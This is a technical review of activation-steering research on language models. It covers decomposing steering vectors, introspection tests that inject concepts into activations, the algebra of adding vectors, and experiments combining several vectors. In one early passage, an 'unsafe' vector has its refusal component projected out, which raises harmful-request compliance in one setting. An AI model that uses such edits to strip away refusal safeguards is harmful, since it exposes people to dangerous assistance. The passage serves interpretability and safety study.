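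3. Steer the model with each direction on ten general instructions. GPT-5.4 compares the steered and unsteered replies and proposes a label.
4. Steer on new instructions and have a language model score from 0 to 2 how well the replies fit the label. Keep a direction if it averages above 1, is relevant to the dataset, and wins a majority vote of several judges, who also weed out duplicates.

The labels therefore describe how steering with a direction changes the output. This answers part of the objection about negative strengths, because the autoencoder can learn a direction that points away from a concept, and steering with that direction will show its effect.

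Thirty-six of the 128 candidate directions (16 in each of eight settings) survived. In the later layer of Qwen, the medical vector split into cell signalling, treatments, diseases, and talk of studies and findings. One part in Llama was just frequent use of the word "patients". The unsafe vector's parts included hacking, explosives, human trafficking and disinformation, but also claims that the request was illegal, roughly the opposite of what one would expect the vector to add.

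Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether the refusal part mattered by removing it:

v′ = v − (v · r) · r,

where v is the unsafe vector and r the refusal direction, both scaled to length 1. They measured compliance with harmful requests on a benchmark called StrongREJECT:

| Setting | Unsteered | Unsafe vector | Refusal part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
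| Llama, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The effect is large in only one of the four settings, but in that setting it persisted after the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start (0.373). This is good evidence that a single steering vector can contain parts that work against each other, so when such a vector fails to blend with a prompt, the cause may be within the vector itself.

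But the list of parts depends heavily on the method. On the unsafe data for Qwen's layer 13, enlarging the autoencoder from 16 to 128 features raised the number of surviving parts from 7 to 33. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, gave parts that were about as consistent as the autoencoder's but different in content. On the unsafe data for Llama's layer 23, it yielded only the word "online", where the autoencoder had found disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives. Hiramatsu and colleagues also put randomly chosen single differences through the same filter. Only 13 survived, so the autoencoder contributes something. But the survivors were more consistent than the mean-difference vector in five of the seven settings that had any survivors. The researchers say the decomposition isn't unique, and they have no human labels to check the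 language models' labels against.

Their measure of consistency can also penalize blending. They steered the model on 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each reply, and calculated how similar the names were. The parts averaged higher than the whole vector in seven of the eight settings. But the names for the cell-signalling part include "epithelial cells in pearl formation", and those for the whole medical vector include "cat immune response". Presumably the instructions were about pearls and cats. Both names seem to combine the vector's concept with the instruction's, as we would expect from integration, but they lower the score because they differ from the names on other prompts. A vector that inserted "patients" everywhere would score higher. Someone could reread the replies alongside their instructions and count how many really combine the two.

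### Asking the model what was added

Adding a vector to a model and asking the model what the vector represents is quicker than labelling the vector's parts, which requires a dataset and a lot of judging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced this test with Anthropic's Claude models. The experimenters tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one.

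*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran the test with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. The experimenters made each vector from a "Tell me about" prompt, as in *Steering Awareness*, but with 100 baseline words. They added it at layer 37 with a coefficient of 4, in 100 trials per concept. A trial counted as a full success only if the model reported a thought before or while naming the concept.

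On average, Gemma reported a thought in 38.2% of the trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. The rate varied widely by concept, with 55 concepts reaching at least 90% and 63 never detected. When Gemma did report a thought, it named the right concept 47% of the time for concepts it rarely detected and 66% of the time for those it detected most reliably. For a sample of 100 concepts, the experimenters began Gemma's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, and Gemma then named the right concept in about 58% of trials.

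Gemma gave no false alarms when prompts were numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", but "Trial 30" reliably made it falsely report a thought about apples. Without an explanation of the experiment, it gave more false alarms and detected fewer injections. The base model, which had no chat training, claimed to detect an injected thought roughly 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

Naming the concept is weak evidence that the model can inspect its own activations. As *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out, a model with a "bread" direction added in a late layer will unsurprisingly write "bread". This is much like the wedding experiment on GPT-2-XL, except that the prompt asks a question that the word would answer. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) supports this suspicion. Llama-3.1-8B named the concept 20% of the time in the original format, but its performance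 collapsed when it had to pick the concept from a list. A list should help a model that knows the answer, but it would help much less if the vector only made one word more likely, because the model has to answer with a letter instead of the word.

When a model notices that a vector has been injected, this is harder to explain as the vector just making certain words more likely, but it is weaker evidence about the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces noticing an injection and naming its concept to largely separate parts of the network, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that detection doesn't depend on the content. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected nine concepts into the stored activations of earlier text. When the prompt included a document explaining how such detection could work, the model reported the injection in 39.9% of cases,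 with 0.8% false alarms. Without the document, the injection had a negligible effect on its answers.

Some of Gemma's failures are more relevant to blending than its successes. It denied detecting anything in all 100 trials with "Mirrors", but one of those answers also mentioned "the inherent limitations of self-perception". Self-perception relates to both mirrors and a question about one's own thoughts, so this answer might integrate the two, although the test counts it as a miss. But an unsteered model might also mention self-perception when asked about its thoughts.

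### A second model that describes activations

In the self-report test, the steered model also writes the answer, so the vector can affect the wording directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a separate model to write the description. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. Both models start as copies of Qwen3-8B, the model under study.

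For the injection test, they made contrast vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages. They dropped "Xylophones" because its vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. They added each vector at layer 12, at every position in 48 educational web documents. The standard strength equals the median length of the activations there, so the result is comparable to an even mixture of two prompts. A language model then judged whether the description was noticeably about the concept or drifting towards it.

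Bazzani and Mossing plot the concept-presence rates as curves, which are mainly informative for comparing conditions. The basic version described the concept more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24, even though it was trained only on layer 24. A version that received layers 8 to 35 detected the injections better, which they don't find surprising because the injection happens at layer 12. Rewarding factual accuracy made the descriptions more accurate about the text but less sensitive to the injected concepts.

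The drop at layer 24 has at least two explanations. The model may have used the concept to change its representation of the document, so that "bread" no longer appears separately, which would be a step towards integration. Or the concept may have faded as later layers added other information, which would be a step towards replacement. The scoring can't distinguish between these because it covers only the injected concept. Scoring the same descriptions for the document's own topic as well would make this a test of mixing.

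The descriptions often contain false claims, and a describer that receives a steered activation may itself drift towards the concept, much as the steered model would. A concept missing from the description may still be present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and the reader being able to put it into words. The describer's training reward depends on rebuilding the activation, so a description can score well by repeating the source text while leaving out what an experimenter wants to know.

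### Reading out two concepts at once

The most direct test of whether a model combines two concepts would be to inject both, let the later layers process them, and check whether the readout contains one concept, both, or an idea that follows only from the pair. No published experiment seems to do this.

A few papers come close. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well individually, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. Gemma detected both A minus B and B minus A in 23.3% of the pairs, but the experimenters scored only detection, not what Gemma named. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows a model an image and asks for the main object and the injected concept in separate slots, which tests whether the model can keep the two apart. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) steers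 towards two concepts at once and has the model choose between answers, one of which matches both. This tests the model's behaviour without reading its activations.

An experimenter could run the missing test using the natural language autoencoder with small changes. They would add the vectors for anger and weddings at layer 12, separately and together, and collect descriptions from layer 24. Reading at layer 12 would prove little, because the sum already contains both vectors. Judges who don't know which vectors were added would record whether each description mentions anger, a wedding, or a combination such as a furious bride.

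Even a description of a furious bride wouldn't show that the model under study had combined the two concepts, because the describer is also a language model and could invent her from "anger" and "wedding" on its own. To check for this, the experimenter could make both vectors at layer 24 and add them to the activation just before the describer receives it, so that the layers between 12 and 24 never process the pair. If the furious bride appears as often as she does when the vectors are added at layer 12, the describer is doing the combining. If she appears mainly when they are added at layer 12, the combination probably happened inside the model under study.

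## Why adding activations can combine concepts, and what a sum cannot express

Whether a model combines vectors for anger and weddings into one idea, such as a furious bride, depends on the layers after the addition. Some algebra helps predict when the sum preserves both vectors and which meanings it loses.

### Sums of word vectors

Researchers added vectors to combine meanings well before anyone steered a language model. A word vector is a list of numbers that a small network learns for a word by predicting the words around it. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that adding the vectors for "Russian" and "river" gives a vector close to the one for "Volga River".

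This works because the vectors are related to the logarithms of probabilities, so adding two vectors roughly multiplies the probabilities that they give to nearby words. Multiplying is quite different from averaging, as some made-up numbers show:

| Next word | After dogs | After weddings | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leash | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| bouquet | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
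| family | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The average favours words that fit either topic. The product favours "family", which fits both, so addition works like a logical AND.

Adding two prompts' activations after the last layer of a language model has the same effect. The model multiplies its final activation h by a matrix U to get a score for each word, and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Leaving aside the final normalisation,

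exp(U(h₁ + h₂)) = exp(Uh₁) · exp(Uh₂),

so the mixture's probabilities are proportional to the product of the two prompts' probabilities. That sounds like combining concepts, but "family" is really the bland average again. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) describes addition as cancelling what two word vectors don't share and reinforcing what they do. The ham and cheese sandwiches in the FLAN-T5 experiment lost both fillings in just this way. The comparison is loose, though, because a whole decoder still processed that sum.

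The same paper shows that the sum of two words' vectors is most reliably close to the phrase's own vector when the words occur almost exclusively together. "Dog" and "wedding" often occur apart, so they are a harder case than "Volga" and "River". Still, addition did surprisingly well on short phrases. *Aligning Packed Dependency Trees* (2016) reports that Mitchell and Lapata found simple sums and products of word vectors no worse than complex functions at matching human judgements of similarity.

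Similar arithmetic worked in early image generators, where a smiling woman minus a neutral-faced woman plus a neutral-faced man gave a smiling man. But a portrait has only one face, so the sum does not have to encode whose smile it is.

### How much of each vector survives

Suppose a later layer detects a concept by projection, meaning that it measures how far an activation extends along the concept's direction. Take a vector u of length a and a vector v of length b, with a cosine similarity of r. The sum's component along v is

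(u + v) · v/b = a·r + b.

If the vectors are perpendicular, r is 0 and the layer finds all of v. Otherwise, u adds to v or takes away from it:

- With a = b = 1 and r = −0.45, the component is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so about half of v survives.
- With a = 3, b = 1 and r = −0.45, it is 1 − 1.35 = −0.35. The layer now finds the opposite of v, even though the experimenter added v with a positive sign.

At this cosine, the reversal happens once u is more than 2.2 times as long as v, so an experimenter who scales up one vector because its effect is weak can accidentally reverse the other.

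When the vectors for two concepts have positive overlap, adding one also adds some of the other. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed a measure of the model's belief that a text involved anger.

Some overlap is unavoidable because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls this superposition, where a layer with n dimensions may represent many more than n features as directions. When there are far more vectors than dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between them is at least about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 dimensions that is 0.1, or nearly 6 degrees away from perpendicular. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore repeats a mathematically impossible claim when it says that 100 dimensions can easily fit 100,000 vectors at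 angles of 88 to 92 degrees.

GPT-2-XL has 1,600 dimensions, which lowers this minimum to 0.025. With an overlap that small, one other concept barely affects a reading, but a hundred concepts of equal strength, with overlaps of random sign, would shift it by about √100 × 0.025 = 0.25. Vectors for related behaviours can overlap by much more than 0.025.

The formula assumes that the layer reads along v itself, which isn't guaranteed. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that part of a steering vector may have no effect on the output. If two vectors overlap only in that part, their cosine would predict a conflict that doesn't happen.

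Even reading both vectors perfectly is not the same as integrating their concepts. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, quote a decomposition of "apple" into 0.16 of fruit, 0.22 of mobile phones and IT, and several other parts. The vector holds both meanings, but this doesn't imply that the model is representing a single object that is both a fruit and a phone.

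### Angle and length

Because of normalisation, every added vector shrinks the base prompt's share of the result. Adding k vectors to the base prompt's activation, all perpendicular to it and to each other and each as long as it is, lowers the cosine between the base prompt and the sum to 1/√(1 + k). That is 0.71 for one vector, 0.5 for three and 0.33 for eight. A single vector with a coefficient of 4 lowers it to 0.24, so increasing a vector's strength reduces the base prompt's share faster than adding more vectors does.

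Adding a vector to an activation changes both its angle and its length (or norm). Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate these two effects in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers detected each concept about as well from activations rescaled to length 1 as from the originals, while classifiers given only the length did little better than guessing. This supports treating coefficients as angles, as in the calculation for FLAN-T5.

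They then compared six ways of steering, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. The most useful comparison is between methods that reach the same cosine with the concept direction, which they call γ. One method adds as much of the vector as each token needs. Another turns the activation to the right angle and restores its original length. A variant of the second multiplies the length by a factor, β. For an activation of length 1 that starts perpendicular to the concept, a γ of 0.7 works out as follows:

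| Method | Concept part | Everything else | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Turn, keep the length | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Turn, β = 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.20 |

The models behaved differently even though all three activations point in the same direction. With the length held fixed, perplexity rose sharply at high γ and scores on a general knowledge test dropped. Adding the vector did less harm. Raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

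Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that an activation of fixed length has limited capacity, so a strong concept displaces what the model needs to write fluently. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, at least in the Llama models, because the next layer receives the same rescaled input in all three cases. A simpler possibility is that later layers' outputs change a longer activation relatively less, as in T5, so outputs distorted by steering do less damage. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the experiments cover steering towards only one concept at a time.

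### Layers that respond to the pair

So far, each concept could have been alone in the activation apart from some interference. To get a furious bride, some part of the model has to respond to the pair in a way that it doesn't respond to either concept. The nonlinear steps inside the feed-forward parts can do this. Imagine a unit that computes

max(0, anger + wedding − 1.5).

If anger and wedding are both at 1, the result is 0.5. If one is at 1 and the other is at 0, the result is 0. The unit therefore detects the combination, and it could make "bride" and "screamed" more likely together.

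The same unit also outputs 0.5 when anger has a coefficient of 2 and wedding has a coefficient of 0. A large coefficient can activate a detector for a combination when one of the concepts is missing, so strong steering can produce output that neither concept normally leads to, even though the two haven't blended.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show that a model's output can change unevenly as one activation is mixed into another. They took activations A and B from two prompts after the first layer and replaced the last token's activation with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. When the prompts were similar ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), the output of a small Qwen2 model changed almost evenly as α increased. When one prompt ended in "very" and the other in "in", the output barely changed at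 first, then changed sharply, then barely changed again.

On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and in models with more training. It was smoother after layer 7 than after layer 1, but still clear. Gemma did not fit the general pattern.

Inside the flat stretches, one prompt has replaced the other, so a blend could only appear near the jump. An α of 0.5 gives the same direction as a mixing coefficient of 1, and an α of 0.6 gives the same direction as a coefficient of 1.5. Over that range, FLAN-T5's answer about the poetry competition and the broken leg went from triumph to devastation. This change may be such a jump, although Janiak and colleagues studied decoder-only models and changed only one position.

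A model may also discard a mixture in its early layers. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, studied a method that gives a model a weighted average of token embeddings instead of a single token. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the intermediate layers made nearly the same predictions from the average as from the most likely token alone. They conclude that the average collapses to one interpretation within the first few layers.

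But there was little to collapse, because the weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 96 to 4 split between two tokens. An experiment with even splits would be much more informative. Small models they trained from scratch to reason in vectors did show signs of keeping several possible next steps open.

### A proud loser and a sad winner

Suppose a model stored the phrase "a proud loser and a sad winner" as the sum of its words' vectors. Addition ignores order, so

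proud + loser + sad + winner = sad + loser + proud + winner,

and the vector would fit "a sad loser and a proud winner" equally well. All four concepts are there at full strength, but nothing records who is proud. This is the binding problem, and better directions or smaller coefficients don't solve it.

*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) accepts this loss to train models faster. For part of training, the model processes averages of neighbouring tokens' embeddings and predicts the tokens in the next group without their order. A model trained only this way writes nonsense, so the method switches back to ordinary text for the rest of training.

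A sum can preserve which property belongs to whom if each property is first marked with its owner. Suppose a matrix M turns any property into a property of the loser, and a matrix N turns it into a property of the winner. Then M·proud + N·sad is generally different from M·sad + N·proud. Two papers on word vectors use similar methods. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* attaches labels to the surrounding words, and *Aligning Packed Dependency Trees* changes the vectors according to the grammatical relation between the words.

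When a language model reads a sentence about anger, it may well mark who is angry. But a steering vector averaged over many unrelated sentences about anger has no such mark. If an experimenter adds it to a wedding vector, either the bride or the caterer could be furious, and the model will probably write about whichever is more common in its training text.

Mixing whole prompts preserves more, because the procedure adds activations position by position. Take two prompts of four tokens each:

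| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | The | winner | was | proud |
| Mixing prompt | The | loser | was | sad |

The nouns stay at position 2 and the adjectives at position 4, so the sentence keeps its shape. Now swap the adjectives and mix "The winner was sad" with "The loser was proud". If the addition happens before the first layer, with a coefficient of 1, both mixtures give exactly the same numbers at every position. No later layer can tell them apart. (A coefficient of 2 would avoid the tie, because everything from the mixing prompt would be twice as strong.)

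A few layers later the mixtures differ, because attention has added information about "winner" to the activation at "proud". This is a reason to expect late additions to combine sentences better, as the FLAN-T5 experimenter believed they did. An experimenter could easily test this by mixing both pairs at each layer in turn, asking the model who is proud, and looking for the first layer at which the two sets of answers differ.

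Separate positions are useful for copying as well as pairing. Song and colleagues trained tiny models on a task in which a segment such as A, B, C appears once, and the model has to write C when A, B appears again. A model with two attention layers learned the rule and applied it to longer segments and unfamiliar token frequencies, while a model with one layer learned only which tokens were common. In the two-layer model, one layer handled positions and the other matched tokens. This mechanism can't work within a single summed vector, because the vector has no separate positions.

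### Prompts with examples of several tasks

An ordinary prompt can also mix tasks, which allows a comparison without editing the activations. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used prompts with 20 examples of each of several tasks, in random order, followed by a new question. One set of tasks was addition with the answer in digits, English, French or Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave a probability of 52% to one correct form of the answer and between 11% and 22% to each of the other three.

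They ran 100 prompts for each of four sets of tasks on three large models. In every case, at least two tasks received a non-negligible median probability, though the shares were rarely equal, and no model gave much probability to the task of naming a word's last letter. A model doesn't need training on mixed prompts to divide its probability this way. A small GPT-2 model, trained on prompts that each contained one retrieval task, split its probability about evenly between two tasks when a prompt contained equal numbers of examples of each.

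Xiong and colleagues recorded task vectors from Llama-3 8B. These are activations that hold what the model has learned about a task from the examples in its prompt. In a plot of these vectors, those from prompts that mixed tasks lay between those from single-task prompts, and roughly in the middle when the mix was even. The plot has only two axes, chosen to separate the tasks as well as possible, so the mixed vectors could still differ from a plain average in a direction it doesn't show.

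They also built the mixture themselves. For two tasks with vectors V₁ and V₂, they patched

V = λ·V₁ + (1 − λ)·V₂

into a prompt without examples and varied λ from 0 to 1. The model again gave probability to both tasks' answers. But it gave more to irrelevant outputs than with mixed examples, and the shares followed λ less closely. When the tasks were translating numbers into German and into Italian, irrelevant outputs took a large part of the total, although the two right answers were usually still the top two. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging vectors is enough to produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

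Later work adds to the explanation. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task vector as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for function vectors. They extracted one vector per example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the question. A weighted sum of these vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full prompt's vector and recovered most of that vector's effect on prompts without examples.

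Adding these vectors can combine concepts partly because they come from attention heads, whose outputs are already weighted averages. It is less obvious that one set of weights would fit a whole batch of prompts. The weights do change when some examples are ambiguous, such as a verb with the same present and past form. In one test with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when examples couldn't attend to each other, and 61% when they could. Averaging two saved vectors loses this adjustment, which might explain some of the irrelevant outputs. Wang and colleagues do not determine how the later, nonlinear layers process the sum.

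It is also unclear how much of a task one activation can hold. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) replaced the activation at the last token of the examples with another task's average, testing each of 28 layers, and the intervention failed. Xiong and colleagues' patching did work, so the position probably matters a great deal.

### Two possible answers and one combined answer

Suppose a prompt mixes examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and then asks about "hot". The antonym is "cold" and the translation is "chaud". A model that gives each answer 50% probability is doing both tasks in the sense of Xiong and colleagues. The integrated answer is "froid", French for "cold", which neither task produces on its own.

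Xiong and colleagues suggest thinking of the output as a weighted average over tasks:

P(output) ≈ Σ P(output | task) · P(task)

They call this an over-simplification, but it makes the difference clear. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it. If "froid" has a probability of 1% under each task alone, every mixture of the two also gives it 1%. Integration requires a higher probability than either task gives alone, and a model that only averages the two tasks' probabilities can't produce it. Multiplying the probabilities, as in the word-vector argument, could, but only if both tasks already give "froid" a reasonable chance.

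The experiments weren't designed to find answers that combine both tasks. A number has no translation that is both German and Italian, and the experiments would have counted an unexpected answer as irrelevant. The model also tends to continue with only one task after the first token, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. A reader would therefore see "chaud" in some runs and "cold" in others.

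When a model chooses between two answers, the combined effect of two influences can look larger than the sum of their separate effects, even if the influences simply add in log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopath, answering yes-or-no questions, while also steering it towards that persona with a mean-difference vector. They fitted a mathematical model in which examples and steering both add to the persona's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the persona's probability. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones.

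Say the log-odds start at −4, and the examples and the vector contribute 3 each (these numbers are invented):

| | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 2% |
| Examples only | −1 | 27% |
| Vector only | −1 | 27% |
| Both | 2 | 88% |

Together they raise the probability by 86 percentage points, compared with 25 for each alone. This jump comes entirely from converting log-odds to probabilities, and the model is still choosing between "yes" and "no", so the result doesn't show that the two influences have merged into something new. To test for integration, an experimenter would have to patch in the average of the antonym and translation vectors and compare how often the model writes "froid" with how often it does so for each vector alone.

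## Experiments that apply several steering vectors at once

Composition means applying two or more steering vectors in the same run to get all their effects. Turner and colleagues (2023) reported that combining their love and wedding vectors worked "sometimes", and results over the next two years were just as mixed. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, merged the vectors for several behaviours into one. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, count eight ways of merging vectors, including sums and weighted averages, all of which steered less reliably than the single vectors. Some merged vectors suppressed a behaviour entirely, and a few made the model's output collapse. Applying each vector at its own layer worked better than merging them.

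Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, also used a separate layer for each vector and got one model to follow two constraints at once on a small set of prompts. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-Property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, combined language, safety and formality in one model by changing every attention head in every layer. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, review this work and point out that none of it explains why combinations succeed or fail.

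### A language vector and a conciseness vector

Kang and colleagues made mean-difference vectors for nine languages (each against English), conciseness, and a third property related to refusals. The conciseness vector came from 540 prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". They scaled every vector to a length of 1, so the coefficient alone set the size of the addition. Then they tried each vector on its own in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at four layers and five strengths.

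Language steering worked best early in the model and almost never worked at the latest of the four layers tested. Conciseness steering worked best a little later than language steering. The combined runs therefore added the language vector about a fifth of the way through each model and the conciseness vector just before the middle (layers 6 and 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B).

They scored the replies to 70 prompts by how many were in the right language, how much shorter they were than unsteered replies, and how relevant a language model judged them to be. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. For comparison, they wrote the instructions into the prompt, as in "Answer in German. The answer should be brief."

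Steering with both vectors mostly scored below these written instructions, and the results varied a lot between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B did best, with high scores in most languages. Even some of the successes are rather poor. In one printed example, the question is how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. The output from the steered Llama-3.1-8B is that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. This reply is short and in German, but it has two grammatical mistakes and doesn't mention herd immunity.

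Combining the language vector with the refusal-related vector did better, beating the written instructions on average in all four models. Adding all three vectors at once also beat the prompt in every model. But safety training makes models resist written requests for the behavior that the refusal-related vector induces, so the prompt is a weak baseline for these two combinations and a strong one for conciseness. Comparing each pair with its prompt therefore doesn't show which pair combined better.

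### Do perpendicular vectors combine better?

To explain their results, Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are perpendicular, and that perpendicularity may even be a requirement. The language and refusal-related vectors were almost exactly perpendicular throughout the models. The language and conciseness vectors were nearly perpendicular too, but had a slight positive cosine similarity in the late layers.

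However, the overlap is in the late layers, and the experimenters added the two vectors before the middle of the model. They also measured each cosine between vectors from the same layer, but the combined runs used vectors from different layers. A more relevant measurement would compare the direction of the change that the language vector has caused by layer 14 with the direction of the conciseness vector at that layer.

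The overlap was also larger for languages whose text the model splits into more tokens. Since the conciseness score counts tokens, the same short answer could get different scores in German and Korean. That could explain some of the variation between languages even if the vectors don't interfere with each other.

A comparison of individual languages offers a little more support. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal-related vector made steering worse than using the language vector alone only in German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in the late layers. Two languages picked at random from the nine would match the top two once in 36 times. But with four models and two pairs of properties to check, the chance of finding at least one such match by chance is roughly 20%. Kang and colleagues call the support preliminary and the relationship imperfect.

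### Pairs of writing traits

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested many more properties in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They made mean-difference vectors for 36 writing traits, such as similes, sarcasm and the style of a children's book, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they computed the vector from answers the models wrote to everyday questions when told to show the trait or avoid it.

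Another language model scored each steered reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers searched for the layer (16 or 20) and coefficient that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. A formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to produce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. This makes sense because steering adds the same vector at every token, and a formal tone can affect every word, whereas a rhyme matters only at the end of a line.

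They then applied two vectors at a time, in four ways:

- Perpendicular: if both traits use the same layer, remove from the second vector whatever points along the first, then add both.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer, moving one of them down a layer if they would otherwise share.
- Tuned mean: multiply each vector by its own coefficient and add the average.
- Unit mean: scale both vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply by one shared coefficient.

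The trait score below is the average over both traits, and the loss is the drop from what each vector achieved alone.

| Method | Qwen: trait score | Loss | Coherence | Llama: trait score | Loss | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
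| Unit mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost between a fifth and a half of the single-vector effect. The methods that added both vectors at full strength also made the text much less coherent.

That loss of coherence is less surprising given how the researchers chose the coefficients. They had increased each vector's coefficient until it reached the coherence limit or the trait score reached 90, so many vectors were already near the limit before a second was added. If each vector alone lowers coherence by up to 25 points and the losses add, two together could lower it to about 50, close to the scores in the first two rows.

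### Summaries and emails with up to four traits

Subbiah and colleagues also moved the vectors from everyday questions to summaries and emails. Many traits changed a lot even when the researchers applied only one vector. Second-person narration and the use of headers and subheaders became much weaker, while tweet style became stronger. Summaries lost more traits than emails did, perhaps because summaries are normally impersonal. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, since a different language model judged the summaries and emails on a scale from −2 to 2.

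On these tasks, adding more vectors lowered the trait scores for every method. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below, so the steered text expressed the traits weakly or went against them. The unit-mean texts became more coherent as the number of traits rose. Subbiah and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared coefficient should rise with the number of traits.

The arithmetic supports this. The unit-mean formula is

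h′ = h + α · (1/n) · Σ v̂ₖ,

where n is the number of traits, v̂ₖ is the vector for trait k scaled to length 1, and α is the shared coefficient. The researchers set α to twice the average length of the original vectors and left it there. With one trait, this is like a coefficient of about 2 on the original vector. With two traits it is about 1 each, and with four it is about 0.5. Their search for the best single-trait coefficients had started with values from 1 to 5, so with four traits each vector was probably too weak to do much even on its own.

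The same dilution affects comparisons between merging vectors and keeping them apart. Wicaksana and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B towards three or four personas at once. They compared a merged vector with adding each persona's vector at its own fixed layer, and with their own method, SYNC, which picks a layer for each persona at every token. SYNC adds a persona's vector at the layer where the activation has recently moved towards that vector more than towards the others.

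They measured success as Tan and colleagues did, by the slope of the behaviour score against the coefficient. For one of four personas in Llama, the slope was 0.026 with the merged vector, 0.216 with fixed layers and 0.365 with SYNC. SYNC had the highest slope in 21 of the 28 combinations of persona, model and type of vector.

The merged vector is an average, so each of the four personas gets a quarter of its usual strength, while applying each persona's vector at a separate layer keeps it at full strength. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 0.026 and 0.216. SYNC also adds the average of all the vectors at every layer while the model reads the prompt, so its advantage over fixed layers may come partly from steering more rather than from choosing better layers.

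### What happens when the overlap is removed

In the writing experiments, making the vectors perpendicular gave no clear improvement over applying them at different layers. The perpendicular method lost 15.7 points in Llama, compared with 18.9 for different layers, and 28.5 in Qwen, compared with 26.6. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. If overlap were the main reason that vectors fail to combine, making them perpendicular should have helped a lot.

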